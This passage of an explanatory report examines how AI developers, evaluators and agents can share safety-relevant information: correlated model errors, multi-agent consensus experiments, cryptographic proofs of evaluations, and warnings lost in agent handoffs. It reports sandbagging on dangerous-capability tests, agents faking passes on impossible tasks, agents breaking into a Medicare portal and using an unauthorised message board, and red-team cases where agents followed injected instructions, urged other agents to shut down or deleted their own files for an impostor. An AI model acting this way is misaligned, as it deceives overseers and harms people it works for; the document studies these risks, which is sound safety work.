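Fischer and colleagues stress that this does not make the problem unsolvable in practice. A group can make realistic assumptions about timing, or accept a method that reaches a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty. The simplest solution for developers and regulators is to set a deadline and treat a missing reply as a fault. But honest participants who reply late then count towards the number of faults the group can tolerate. If a group of seven can tolerate two faults and one participant misses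 the deadline because it hasn't read the message, the group can tolerate only one liar.

### Agreeing on something false

Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest participants hold the same value, but that value may be false. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, their method can only ensure that every computer uses the same reading. Similarly, if an honest evaluator makes a mistake in a test and reports "no danger", every firm may receive that report and continue even though the protocol has worked perfectly.

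"The Byzantine Generals Problem" recommends using several separate sensors for important readings. The equivalent for safety-relevant information would be to ask several evaluators, or several AI agents, and take a vote. This works as long as few of them are wrong at the same time.

Suppose seven agents check whether a model's code contains a dangerous flaw, and each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose four of the agents run on the same base model and always make the same mistakes. Those four always outvote the other three, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent, even though none of the agents lied.

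The classical theory assumes only that no more than *f* participants fail, whatever the cause, although *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) says that it assumes independent failures. Independence is the usual reason for believing that *f* is small, so without it, knowing that seven participants can tolerate two failures provides little assurance. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) points out that buying agents from different companies does not prove that their failures are independent. It draws on older research into N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes. Experiments showed that working separately is not enough to justify assuming independent mistakes.

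### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

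Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so a group that picks the best models available may lose some diversity. Different company names also don't guarantee that models make independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

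Random guessing is a lenient baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested models on 46 difficult science questions, using a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's tendency to favour certain answers. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still seemed to share some wrong answers, and gave them with high confidence. The sample was small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

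Researchers often convert such correlations into a number of "effective votes". If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, which made them worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, seven agents from one family would be worth about 1.7 votes and seven from different families about 2.3. Mixing families helps, but not nearly as much as the head count suggests.

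A group also cannot make up for correlation by adding members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the number of effective votes has a ceiling if the correlation stays positive. In the formula above, that ceiling is 1/*ρ*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the ceiling at about 2.6 for the models it tested. Its nine judges provided between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes on three sets of language tasks, and the last four added only 0.22.

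The evidence on whether panels are still worthwhile is mixed. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than all its members. The nine judges beat their best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set of tasks but lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. Part of the shortfall is probably due to weaker models outvoting the best one. Still, a group facing a new kind of danger may not know which member is best.

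All these figures describe errors on ordinary tasks, so they are little evidence of what would happen if an attacker searched for an input that fools one base model and then showed that input to every agent running on the model. The correlation between those agents' errors could then be close to 1.

### Agents in consensus experiments

Language-model agents also have trouble reaching agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task with nothing at stake. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposed a number with a reason, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

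Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded when no agents were faulty. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some participants might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones, running each combination 25 times. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse. The malicious agents rarely tricked the others into settling on an invalid number, and most failed runs ran out of time. Whether a stall is dangerous depends on what happens by default. If developers carry on until everyone agrees to pause, an attacker can prevent a pause just by prolonging the discussion. The experiment was easier than Lamport's problem in one respect, because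 malicious agents had to send everyone the same message.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a remedy from classical theory. They asked 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to agree on a number while faulty agents tried to push some of them toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones. In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven faulty ones, but these agents often failed to agree with two. With six, they never agreed in 10 runs of 10 rounds, 10 runs of 20 rounds or 10 runs of 30 rounds.

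The remedy was a filter, run by ordinary software, that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before an agent saw the rest. In one test it always removed six from each end, as if six agents were faulty. Over 10 runs for each number of faulty agents, the success rate rose to 100% from 60% with none, 30% with two and 20% with four.

This suggests leaving the agreement procedure to conventional code and using the agents only to supply judgements. Both experiments used small models, though, and the most capable models of late 2026 might do much better unaided. Anand and Pappas also note that their faulty agents pushed towards the extremes and did not know about the filter, so an adversary that stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it.

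A filter like this would be risky for safety warnings. In the experiment, any number was as good as any other, so discarding outliers did no harm. But if six agents report that a system is safe and a seventh has seen it copy its own weights to an outside server, the filter would discard the seventh agent's report as an outlier. A group that wants to hear such warnings should investigate unusual reports before discarding them.

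### Several warnings, perhaps from one source

Groups can also give repeated warnings too much weight. Suppose Firm A finds a dangerous capability in a test and tells a regulator. Firm B hears about the finding and writes to the regulator too, as does an evaluator that read about it in a newspaper. The regulator now has warnings from three respectable organisations, all based on one test.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) treats participants that rely on the same evidence as a single "epistemic fault domain", because one corrupted source can mislead them all. Different models can belong to the same domain if they read the same faulty log or search the same database. In *SoK*, a survey of security in multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also warn that when agents share models, context or sources, their agreement can make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

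The numbers from the earlier evaluation example, in which one positive result raised the probability of danger from 10% to 64%, show how much this matters. If the regulator receives three warnings, its estimate should depend on how likely they are to come from a single test instead of three independent ones:

| Chance that all three warnings come from one test | Probability that the model is dangerous |
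|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 64% |

Even a 10% chance of a common source raises the probability of a false alarm from about 0.2% to 8%. Likewise, five statements that a model is safe provide no more evidence than one if they all rest on the same negative result.

The regulator should therefore ask each sender what it observed itself and what it heard from others. If Firm B and the evaluator forward Firm A's original signed report instead of summarizing it, the regulator can see that all three messages come from that report. Different original signatures are weaker evidence that reports are independent, since two evaluators may have used the same flawed set of tasks.

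Repeated warnings still make it more likely that the message gets through, and if Firm B checked Firm A's transcripts before passing the warning on, its message adds some evidence. But the regulator would learn more from a new test that is unlikely to fail in the same way. Even a hundred more copies of the first warning would leave the probability of danger at 64%, whereas a positive result from the new test would raise it to about 97% if that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent.

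## Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

An evaluator can't run a new test on Firm A's model without Firm A's help, because nobody else has the weights. Firm A won't give them to a rival, or to a regulator that might leak them. The evaluator won't show Firm A the test questions in advance, because Firm A could train the model on them. Several cryptographic methods can prove something about a secret without revealing it, and some now work on large AI models.

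Firm B needs to establish five things before it can rely on a claim such as "our model completed 7 of 20 network intrusion tasks, which is below the danger threshold of 10".

Firm B needs to know that the score came from particular weights, because Firm A has several models and could have tested a weak one. It also needs to know that the score came from a particular set of tasks, because Firm A could lower the score by swapping in harder ones. The code matters too, including the harness that gives the model its tools, because Firm A could give its model clumsy tools and truthfully report a low score. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a score belongs to the whole configured system and not to the weights alone, since a redesigned interface can change how well the same model does. Firm B also needs to know that the code produced the reported score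 of 7.

Finally, the model that Firm A deploys has to be the one it tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research group FAR.AI, records that workshop participants paid considerable attention to this problem, because test results may no longer be valid once a developer modifies the model.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. If Firm A changes a single weight, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Firm A can therefore publish the hash today and show an inspector the weights next year, and the inspector can confirm that the weights haven't changed.

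A plain hash can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. If Firm A published a hash of its score alone, anyone could hash the numbers from 0 to 20 and see which one matched. Firm A avoids this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it. The result is a cryptographic commitment, which hides the data and prevents Firm A from changing it later.

A commitment doesn't show that the data is good. Firm A could commit to 50 models and later reveal whichever suited it. Hashes also can't show how similar two models are, so when Firm B sees a new hash, it can't tell whether Firm A fixed a typo or retrained the model.

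Firm A can commit to many items at once by building a hash tree. It hashes each item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash is left at the top. It can later reveal one item out of a million along with 20 other hashes, which are enough for Firm B to recompute the top one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses such trees to commit to every intermediate value when a model runs, then reveals the values along a path through the network for the user to check. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof of the same run took 388 seconds. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because the user checks only a sample. It also reveals the weights along the path, so a firm with secret weights would disclose a few more at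 every check.

The evaluator can digitally sign its results by running signing software on a hash of the results and its secret key. This takes a fraction of a second, however large the model is. As with the signed orders to pause, the signature proves only who signed, so Firm B has to trust that the evaluator is honest and that nobody has stolen its key. But if a signed result turns out to be false, the evaluator can't deny having signed it.

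Signed statements are more useful if they go into an append-only public log, where anyone can add an entry but nobody can quietly alter or remove one. The log's operator keeps all entries in a hash tree and regularly publishes the top hash. Readers can check that an entry is included and that each new version of the log contains everything in the old one. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch forged website certificates. A dishonest operator could still show Firm A one version and Firm B another, so readers need to compare top hashes with each other. Readers also can't use the log to find statements that nobody submitted.

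### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes it. The chip can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains this hash and any data the program adds, such as a test score. The signing key never leaves the chip.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a model on protected servers so that the developer and the evaluator could not see each other's secrets. Their prototype ran on Amazon's servers and gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It processed 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Sealing the program only roughly doubled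 the cost. The rest of the increase came from using general-purpose processors, because the protected servers had no GPUs. They expected that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to around five times, but they did not build that version.

They also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, while the uncompressed version on the GPU answered 59%, partly because it also had more room for text. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this kind of compression could make a model look safer than the version people will use.

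Firm B has to trust the company that makes the protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such hardware, including ones that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, interrupt the sealed program at chosen moments, or give the processor false information about where data is stored. They suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can decide which to trust. This makes results harder to forge, but it also makes secrets easier to steal. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of breaking each maker's hardware, independently of the others. With three makers, they have about a 0.01% chance of forging all three results, but a 14% chance of stealing the weights from at least one machine.

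Developers have their own reasons to want this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes it as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

### How zero-knowledge proofs work

Firm A can use a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't need a special chip. The firm runs its model on a question, and its software produces a file showing that the committed weights gave this answer. Anyone can check the file, which reveals nothing else about the weights. Firm B has to trust the mathematics and the code, but not Firm A or a chip maker.

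The software first rewrites the model's run as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main methods for proving that these equations hold. One of them, sumcheck, proves the total of a long list of numbers without the checker adding them up.

Suppose the list has four numbers, 1, 1, 3 and 6, which come from the formula 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The total is 11, but Firm A claims it is 12. Firm B asks for the subtotal for each value of *x*, written as a formula in *x* alone. The correct formula is 2 + 7*x*, which gives 2 when *x* is 0 and 9 when *x* is 1. To defend a total of 12, Firm A has to send a different formula, such as 2 + 8*x*.

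Firm B then picks a random *x* from, say, two billion possible values. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so Firm A's formula is almost certain to give the wrong value there. Firm A has to defend that wrong value in the next round, where Firm B does the same with *y*. At the end, Firm B needs only one value of the original formula, at a random point, and can check it against Firm A's commitment. A list of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. Real systems add random masks so the messages don't reveal the numbers, and replace Firm B's random choices with hashes so Firm A can produce the proof on its own.

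Checking is quick, but producing the proof is slow because it has to cover every intermediate value in the run. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. (Parameters are another name for weights.)

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate this for evaluations of many kinds of model. A developer proves that the model gave each test answer, then publishes the proofs with the overall score and a hash of the weights. The paper's largest language model had only 250,000 parameters, and one proof took 2,781 seconds.

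In November 2026 Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which can produce zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

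In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B for 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

| System | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one new token |
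| zkLLM, 2024, in Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 392 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| VerInf, in Infobae | 400 billion | 51,480 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Sable, 2026, by Solberg | 32 billion | 23 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026, in Help Net Security | 400 billion | 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. FlashProve's speed also depends on proving many requests together. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method, puts FlashProve's time for a single request at 58.8 seconds. In Maverick's method, the user's computer checks the server's calculations on Llama 4, using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data, and the server does no extra work.

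Another way to save time is to prove only part of a run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, committed to the values passing between them, and proved five chunks, three of them chosen at random, in 1,259 seconds. A server that used a different model throughout would be caught. But if the server knows the other two chunks in advance and tampers with one of the remaining 161, it would be caught only about 2% of the time.

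### What the proofs can't yet handle

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens. That is enough for many multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 questions at the full 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours to prove on a single GPU. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, but an agent trying to break into a network may read and write hundreds of thousands.

The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one most companies run. Ordinary AI software rounds fractions, and its rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests it processes at once. Provers need an exact result, so they use a version of the model that works only with whole numbers. Sable's version picked the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers examined 192 replies generated in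 the ordinary way, and none matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every token.

An honest company could therefore fail an exact check of its ordinary replies. It could serve the whole-number version to everyone, with some loss of quality. Alternatively, the check could allow small differences, but it might then also pass a slightly altered model. The preprint *FlashProve-Next* (2026) claims to prove complete replies from ordinary services, but mainly demonstrates this on small models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters.

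The software is another weak point. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to confirm that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, Help Net Security reports.

A more basic problem with Firm A's claim is that the firm sees the test questions, because it produces the proof by running the model on them. The evaluator could use each test only once, or keep the test secret by running it on protected hardware.

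### A worked example

The following protocol adapts the one by Schnabl and colleagues. It assumes protected hardware large enough to run both Firm A's model and a simulated network for it to attack.

1. Firm A posts a signed commitment to its weights on a public log. The evaluator posts one to a package containing the 20 tasks, the harness, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the danger threshold.
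2. A cloud company starts a program on the protected hardware. Firm A and the evaluator have both read its source code, which is public. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and a new encryption key.
3. Firm A and the evaluator check this statement. Each then encrypts its secret files with the key and sends them to the program, which alone can decrypt them.
4. The program checks both sets of files against the commitments on the log and stops if either has changed.
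5. The program runs the test. The chip signs a result containing the two commitments, the program's hash and the score of 7 out of 20, and the program erases everything else.
6. The evaluator posts the signed result on the log.

Firm B downloads the result and checks that the chip's signature is genuine, that the program's hash matches the public source code, and that both commitments were on the log before the test began. This takes seconds, and Firm B never sees the weights or the tasks. It still knows that Firm A did not retrain the model after the test was fixed, and that the evaluator did not change the threshold after seeing the score.

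However, Firm B still has to trust that the evaluator didn't show Firm A the tasks before either of them posted a commitment, and that the package contains a sensible test. If the evaluator publishes the package, anyone can compare it with the commitment and judge the tasks, but the evaluator can't use them again.

The signed result covers only the tested weights, so Firm B needs another check on the deployed model. In the version by Schnabl and colleagues, the deployed model also runs on protected hardware, which refuses to load weights with the wrong hash and signs every reply. South and colleagues suggest challenging the developer to prove that the tested model produced a particular reply. Firm A can then answer customers immediately and produce a proof only if challenged. If Firm A secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, checking 100 random replies would have a 63% chance of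 catching it, and checking 300 would have a 95% chance.

Neither method covers a model that Firm A runs only for itself. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was part of an internal test, so no customer received a reply that anyone could have challenged.

### A true score from a bad test

Even if every check succeeds, Firm B learns only that certain weights, tasks and code produced a score of 7. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

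In the earlier example, an honestly reported negative result lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. Suppose Firm B thinks a developer with a positive result would lie about it a quarter of the time. If Firm B has only the developer's word for a negative result, the chance of danger is 4.4%. A certificate lowers this to 2.3% by ruling out the lie, but no further, because the test still misses 20% of dangerous models.

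If the model recognises the test and deliberately fails it, the certificate is much weaker evidence. A test that never detects the capability leaves the chance of danger at about 10%, no matter how securely the chip signs the score. By contrast, Solberg calculates that an attempt to cheat Sable's proof would succeed roughly once in 10³¹ tries. Whether the model did its best is far more uncertain, so stronger cryptography would hardly change Firm B's estimate.

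Secrecy can make this problem worse. In the protocol above, only the score leaves the machine, so nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model gave up suspiciously early or cheated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to generate passes on impossible tasks, and a sealed machine would have signed those passes too. The program could encrypt the transcripts for an inspector and include their hash in the signed result. The inspector could then look for signs of cheating or giving up early, but the evaluator and Firm A would both have to trust the inspector with details of their work.

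Certificates also don't show whether Firm A left out a worse result. Ding and colleagues list this among the problems with automated research, where a claim may rest on one result picked from many attempts. Suppose the model completes half of such tasks on average. It will score below 10 out of 20 about 41% of the time. If Firm A has the test run five times, there is a 93% chance that at least one score will fall below the threshold. Firm A can then publish only the certificate for that score, and Firm B will find nothing wrong with it.

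If the program has to post an entry before it opens the tasks, the log also works as an advance register of tests, and everyone could see the four discarded attempts. Like any register, it would miss any practice runs Firm A did privately on unprotected computers.

### Sending people instead

The alternative is to let trusted people into the company, as Anthropic did with METR. They can judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks, ask an engineer why the harness lacks an obvious tool, and notice tests that nobody mentioned. A proof can verify only the claim that someone wrote into the code. Inspectors are much better than proofs at finding omitted results and judging how hard a developer tried, and will remain so even if proofs become more efficient.

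A cryptographic check, however, avoids most of the disputes over leaks, access and redaction that come with inspection. Firm B can check Firm A's certificate without entering Firm A's offices, and so could a rival government whose inspectors no company would admit. Everyone who runs the check gets the same result, and it can be repeated for millions of replies, whereas six METR employees have to choose what to read.

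So it makes sense to have people judge whether a test is good and to use cryptography to confirm which model took it. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public receives. Anthropic has not announced that it will use FlashProve in its commercial services, according to Ticong, and the released code is an unmaintained research prototype.

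Developers can already use hashes and logs, which take few resources and could make inspections more reliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received a more complete set of transcripts only after they pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had posted a commitment to each day's transcripts on a public log, the investigators could have checked on their first visit whether any recorded transcript was missing or altered. They would still have had to read the transcripts and trust that OpenAI's systems had recorded everything the agents did.

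## Messages between AI agents

AI agents usually shorten the messages they receive before passing them on, so a warning can disappear even if every agent is honest and every connection works. Hashes and signatures can show whether anyone has altered a message, but because agents alter messages routinely, detecting a change doesn't show that a warning was lost.

### How agents exchange information

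The simplest channel is a direct message, sent by email or in a chat room. Agents can also find channels of their own, such as the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face attack.

Many companies use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job into tasks, hands them to worker agents and combines the results. If the workers never communicate directly, each receives only what the orchestrator passes on. Agents can also share a memory, such as a folder of notes that one agent writes and others read days later. Yang and colleagues point out that stored notes can influence agents after the exchange that produced the notes has ended.

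Agents from different companies need common rules to exchange messages. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely used set of rules for handing work to another agent. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, dates the protocol's first stable version to March 2026. Whoever runs an agent publishes an "agent card", a file listing what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. Other agents read the card and send the agent tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a search engine or a company's files.

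According to *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, a guide from the software company Mastra, the remote agent sees only the caller's request and the task's saved history. If the caller learned yesterday that a file was suspicious but leaves this out of today's request, the remote agent has no way of knowing.

### What the protocols guarantee

Google's early A2A specification requires agents to send messages over HTTP, the standard web protocol, or its encrypted form, HTTPS. A reply shows that the other computer received the request, but not that the agent took notice of a warning in it. During long tasks, the remote agent can send updates to a web address that the caller supplies. Mastra lists missed events as a possible problem, so a caller that receives no update can't tell whether one was lost or never sent.

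The MCP version due for release on 28 July 2026 has a "stateless" core, so a remote server no longer needs a shared store of its callers' sessions (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). This makes large systems easier to run, but it also seems to mean that a warning in one request won't affect the next unless someone repeats or stores it. Callers can also reuse a saved list of tools for a period that the server sets, so they could miss a warning just added to a tool's description.

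Since version 1.0, A2A has had exact rules for signing agent cards. Waxell, a software vendor, explains that the signature proves that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody changed it on the way. *Card Signing*, from the agent-building toolkit AG2, warns that without this protection an attacker could redirect tasks to another computer or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. In AG2, signing a card and checking the signature are separate and optional, so a signature protects only callers that check it.

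The signature covers only the card. A2A protects the messages that follow with standard web logins and encryption. Encryption protects a message between two computers, but an orchestrator in the middle decrypts the message, rewrites it and sends the new version over a second connection. The final recipient can verify that the orchestrator sent this version, but not that it matches the original.

None of these checks shows that a message is true. For example, an MCP server can attach a note to a tool saying that the tool never changes data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that the specification calls all such notes hints and requires callers to treat them as untrusted by default. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the same advice about agent cards, and NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists implicit trust among the protocol's risks.

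False or exaggerated claims of ability can easily cause work to go to the wrong agent. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated AI agents doing five kinds of office work, using ten language models. In one simulation, agents had to choose a reviewer for a contract based on the reviewers' claims about their own abilities. In 149 of 240 runs, they did not choose the reviewer who had the company policy needed to judge the contract.

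### One warning, three handoffs

Suppose a research agent at Firm A downloads a spreadsheet and finds hidden text that gives orders to AI systems. It reports, "This file is untrusted because it contains instructions that didn't come from our staff." The report goes to an orchestrator, which writes a note in shared memory. A memory manager agent condenses the note into a task list, and a coding agent reads the list and opens the file.

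| What can happen to the warning | What the coding agent reads |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator shortens it away | "Sales figures found, see spreadsheet" |
| The orchestrator drops its source | "There may be some issues with the spreadsheet" |
| The memory manager overwrites it | "Spreadsheet saved, ready to import" |
| The task outranks it | The full warning, below an order to finish by noon |

Suppose each of the three handoffs preserves the warning 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then 0.9³, or about 73%, of warnings would reach the coding agent in a usable form. After ten such handoffs, about 35% would remain usable.

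Real handoffs may not be independent. If all the agents run on the same model and tend to drop the same kinds of warning, as many as 90% of warnings could survive all three handoffs, but the other 10% would get lost every time.

### How warnings lose their meaning

One of the simulations by Ma and colleagues measured this kind of loss. The agents started with the transcript of a sales meeting in which a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, although the pricing committee had not approved it. They then wrote a summary, a customer database entry, a sales forecast and an email to the customer, in that order. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or whether anyone had asked it to. The worst model made this mistake in 9 of its 15 runs and the best in 1.

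The first summary got the committee's decision wrong in only 3 of 146 cases, but in 137 it misstated roughly how firm the information was, which Ma and colleagues call its epistemic status. The database entry then misstated the decision itself in 43 of 150 cases. When the agents went through the process a second time, even the summary got the decision wrong in 38 of 96 cases. It seems that qualifications usually get lost first and later agents then mistake an opinion for a decision. "This file is untrusted" is also a qualification, so it may get lost just as easily.

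Handoffs introduced incorrect information in 96 cases. In 60 of them, the agents corrected it at a later step, before it reached the customer.

Ma and colleagues also had an AI auditor examine 100 records of other multi-agent systems. The records came from a collection associated with MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Cemri and others published in 2025. The auditor reported 29 problems. Repeatedly, one agent expressed doubt or set a condition, and a later agent treated the matter as an established fact or a finished step.

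An orchestrator can also strip the source from a warning without the workers noticing. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran 365 sessions with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had an open leader and some had none. In the rest, a hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which the workers received as automatic notices that "Team policy has been updated". Fukui searched everything the workers wrote, including private notes, for signs that they had detected the orchestrator, and found 16 hits, all false positives.

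Hidden orchestrators also made more use of private notes, which the other agents couldn't read. In discussions of an ethical dilemma, with detailed ethical instructions, these notes made up 44% of hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 22% for open leaders and 11% for the workers under a hidden orchestrator. This is only indirect evidence about lost warnings, because Fukui measured private notes and keywords and did not track particular facts from one agent to another.

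The hidden orchestrator made no measurable difference when groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Fukui scored the reviews by keywords, and all 125 groups were credited with finding at least one error. The test may have been too easy to pass, because all 60 groups that received a specification without planted errors also scored at least one hit. In small pilots with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of groups that found any error fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds.

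### Warnings that agents outrank or overwrite

An agent can receive a warning intact and still give more weight to something else. In another of the simulations by Ma and colleagues, an agent had to explain an incident that had an internal cause, while a coworker wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The agent publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the coworker was an intern and in 20% when the coworker was a vice-president with power over the agent. With the vice-president, it also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the real cause.

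In 48 further runs, Ma and colleagues varied the colleague's title and power separately. Power raised the error rate by about 25 percentage points, while the title alone did not raise it, but with so few runs the effect of power could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Deadlines probably matter as well, since removing time pressure reduced misdirected reviews more than any other change they tried in the contract simulation.

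Shared memory is also vulnerable because other people or agents may be able to change what an entry refers to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, long-term memory and their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, persuaded it to help write rules for its chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful instructions, which left the link in Ash's memory unchanged. Ash followed the instructions, tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent the link to another agent unprompted.

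An accurate shared record is also useless if agents don't read it. Ma and colleagues simulated service agents that could each compensate a customer, up to a joint limit. The agents could look up earlier payments, but together they exceeded the limit in 47 of 60 runs. They checked the payment history less often when they were under more pressure to perform.

### When one agent warns another

Agents can also help each other spot danger. A researcher in the study by Shapira and colleagues asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, when their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Nobody had told the agents to compare their work, but Doug saw what Mira had done and warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira explained its reasoning, asked the owner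 for guidance and decided to refuse such requests in future.

The same readiness to share can spread a false alarm. In a follow-up test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking what was going on. However, another agent decoded the text hidden in a fake system update and refused to broadcast it.

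An agent can also fail to carry a warning from one conversation to the next. Ash had grown suspicious of a researcher who kept asking for private information. When the researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation. It accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request.

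A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts, and asked them to ignore the "fake Andy". Both agents suspected a trick and asked the Discord account to confirm its identity. Andy replied, "I am still me, your creator," and they accepted this as proof. One of them described their agreement as "good redundancy".

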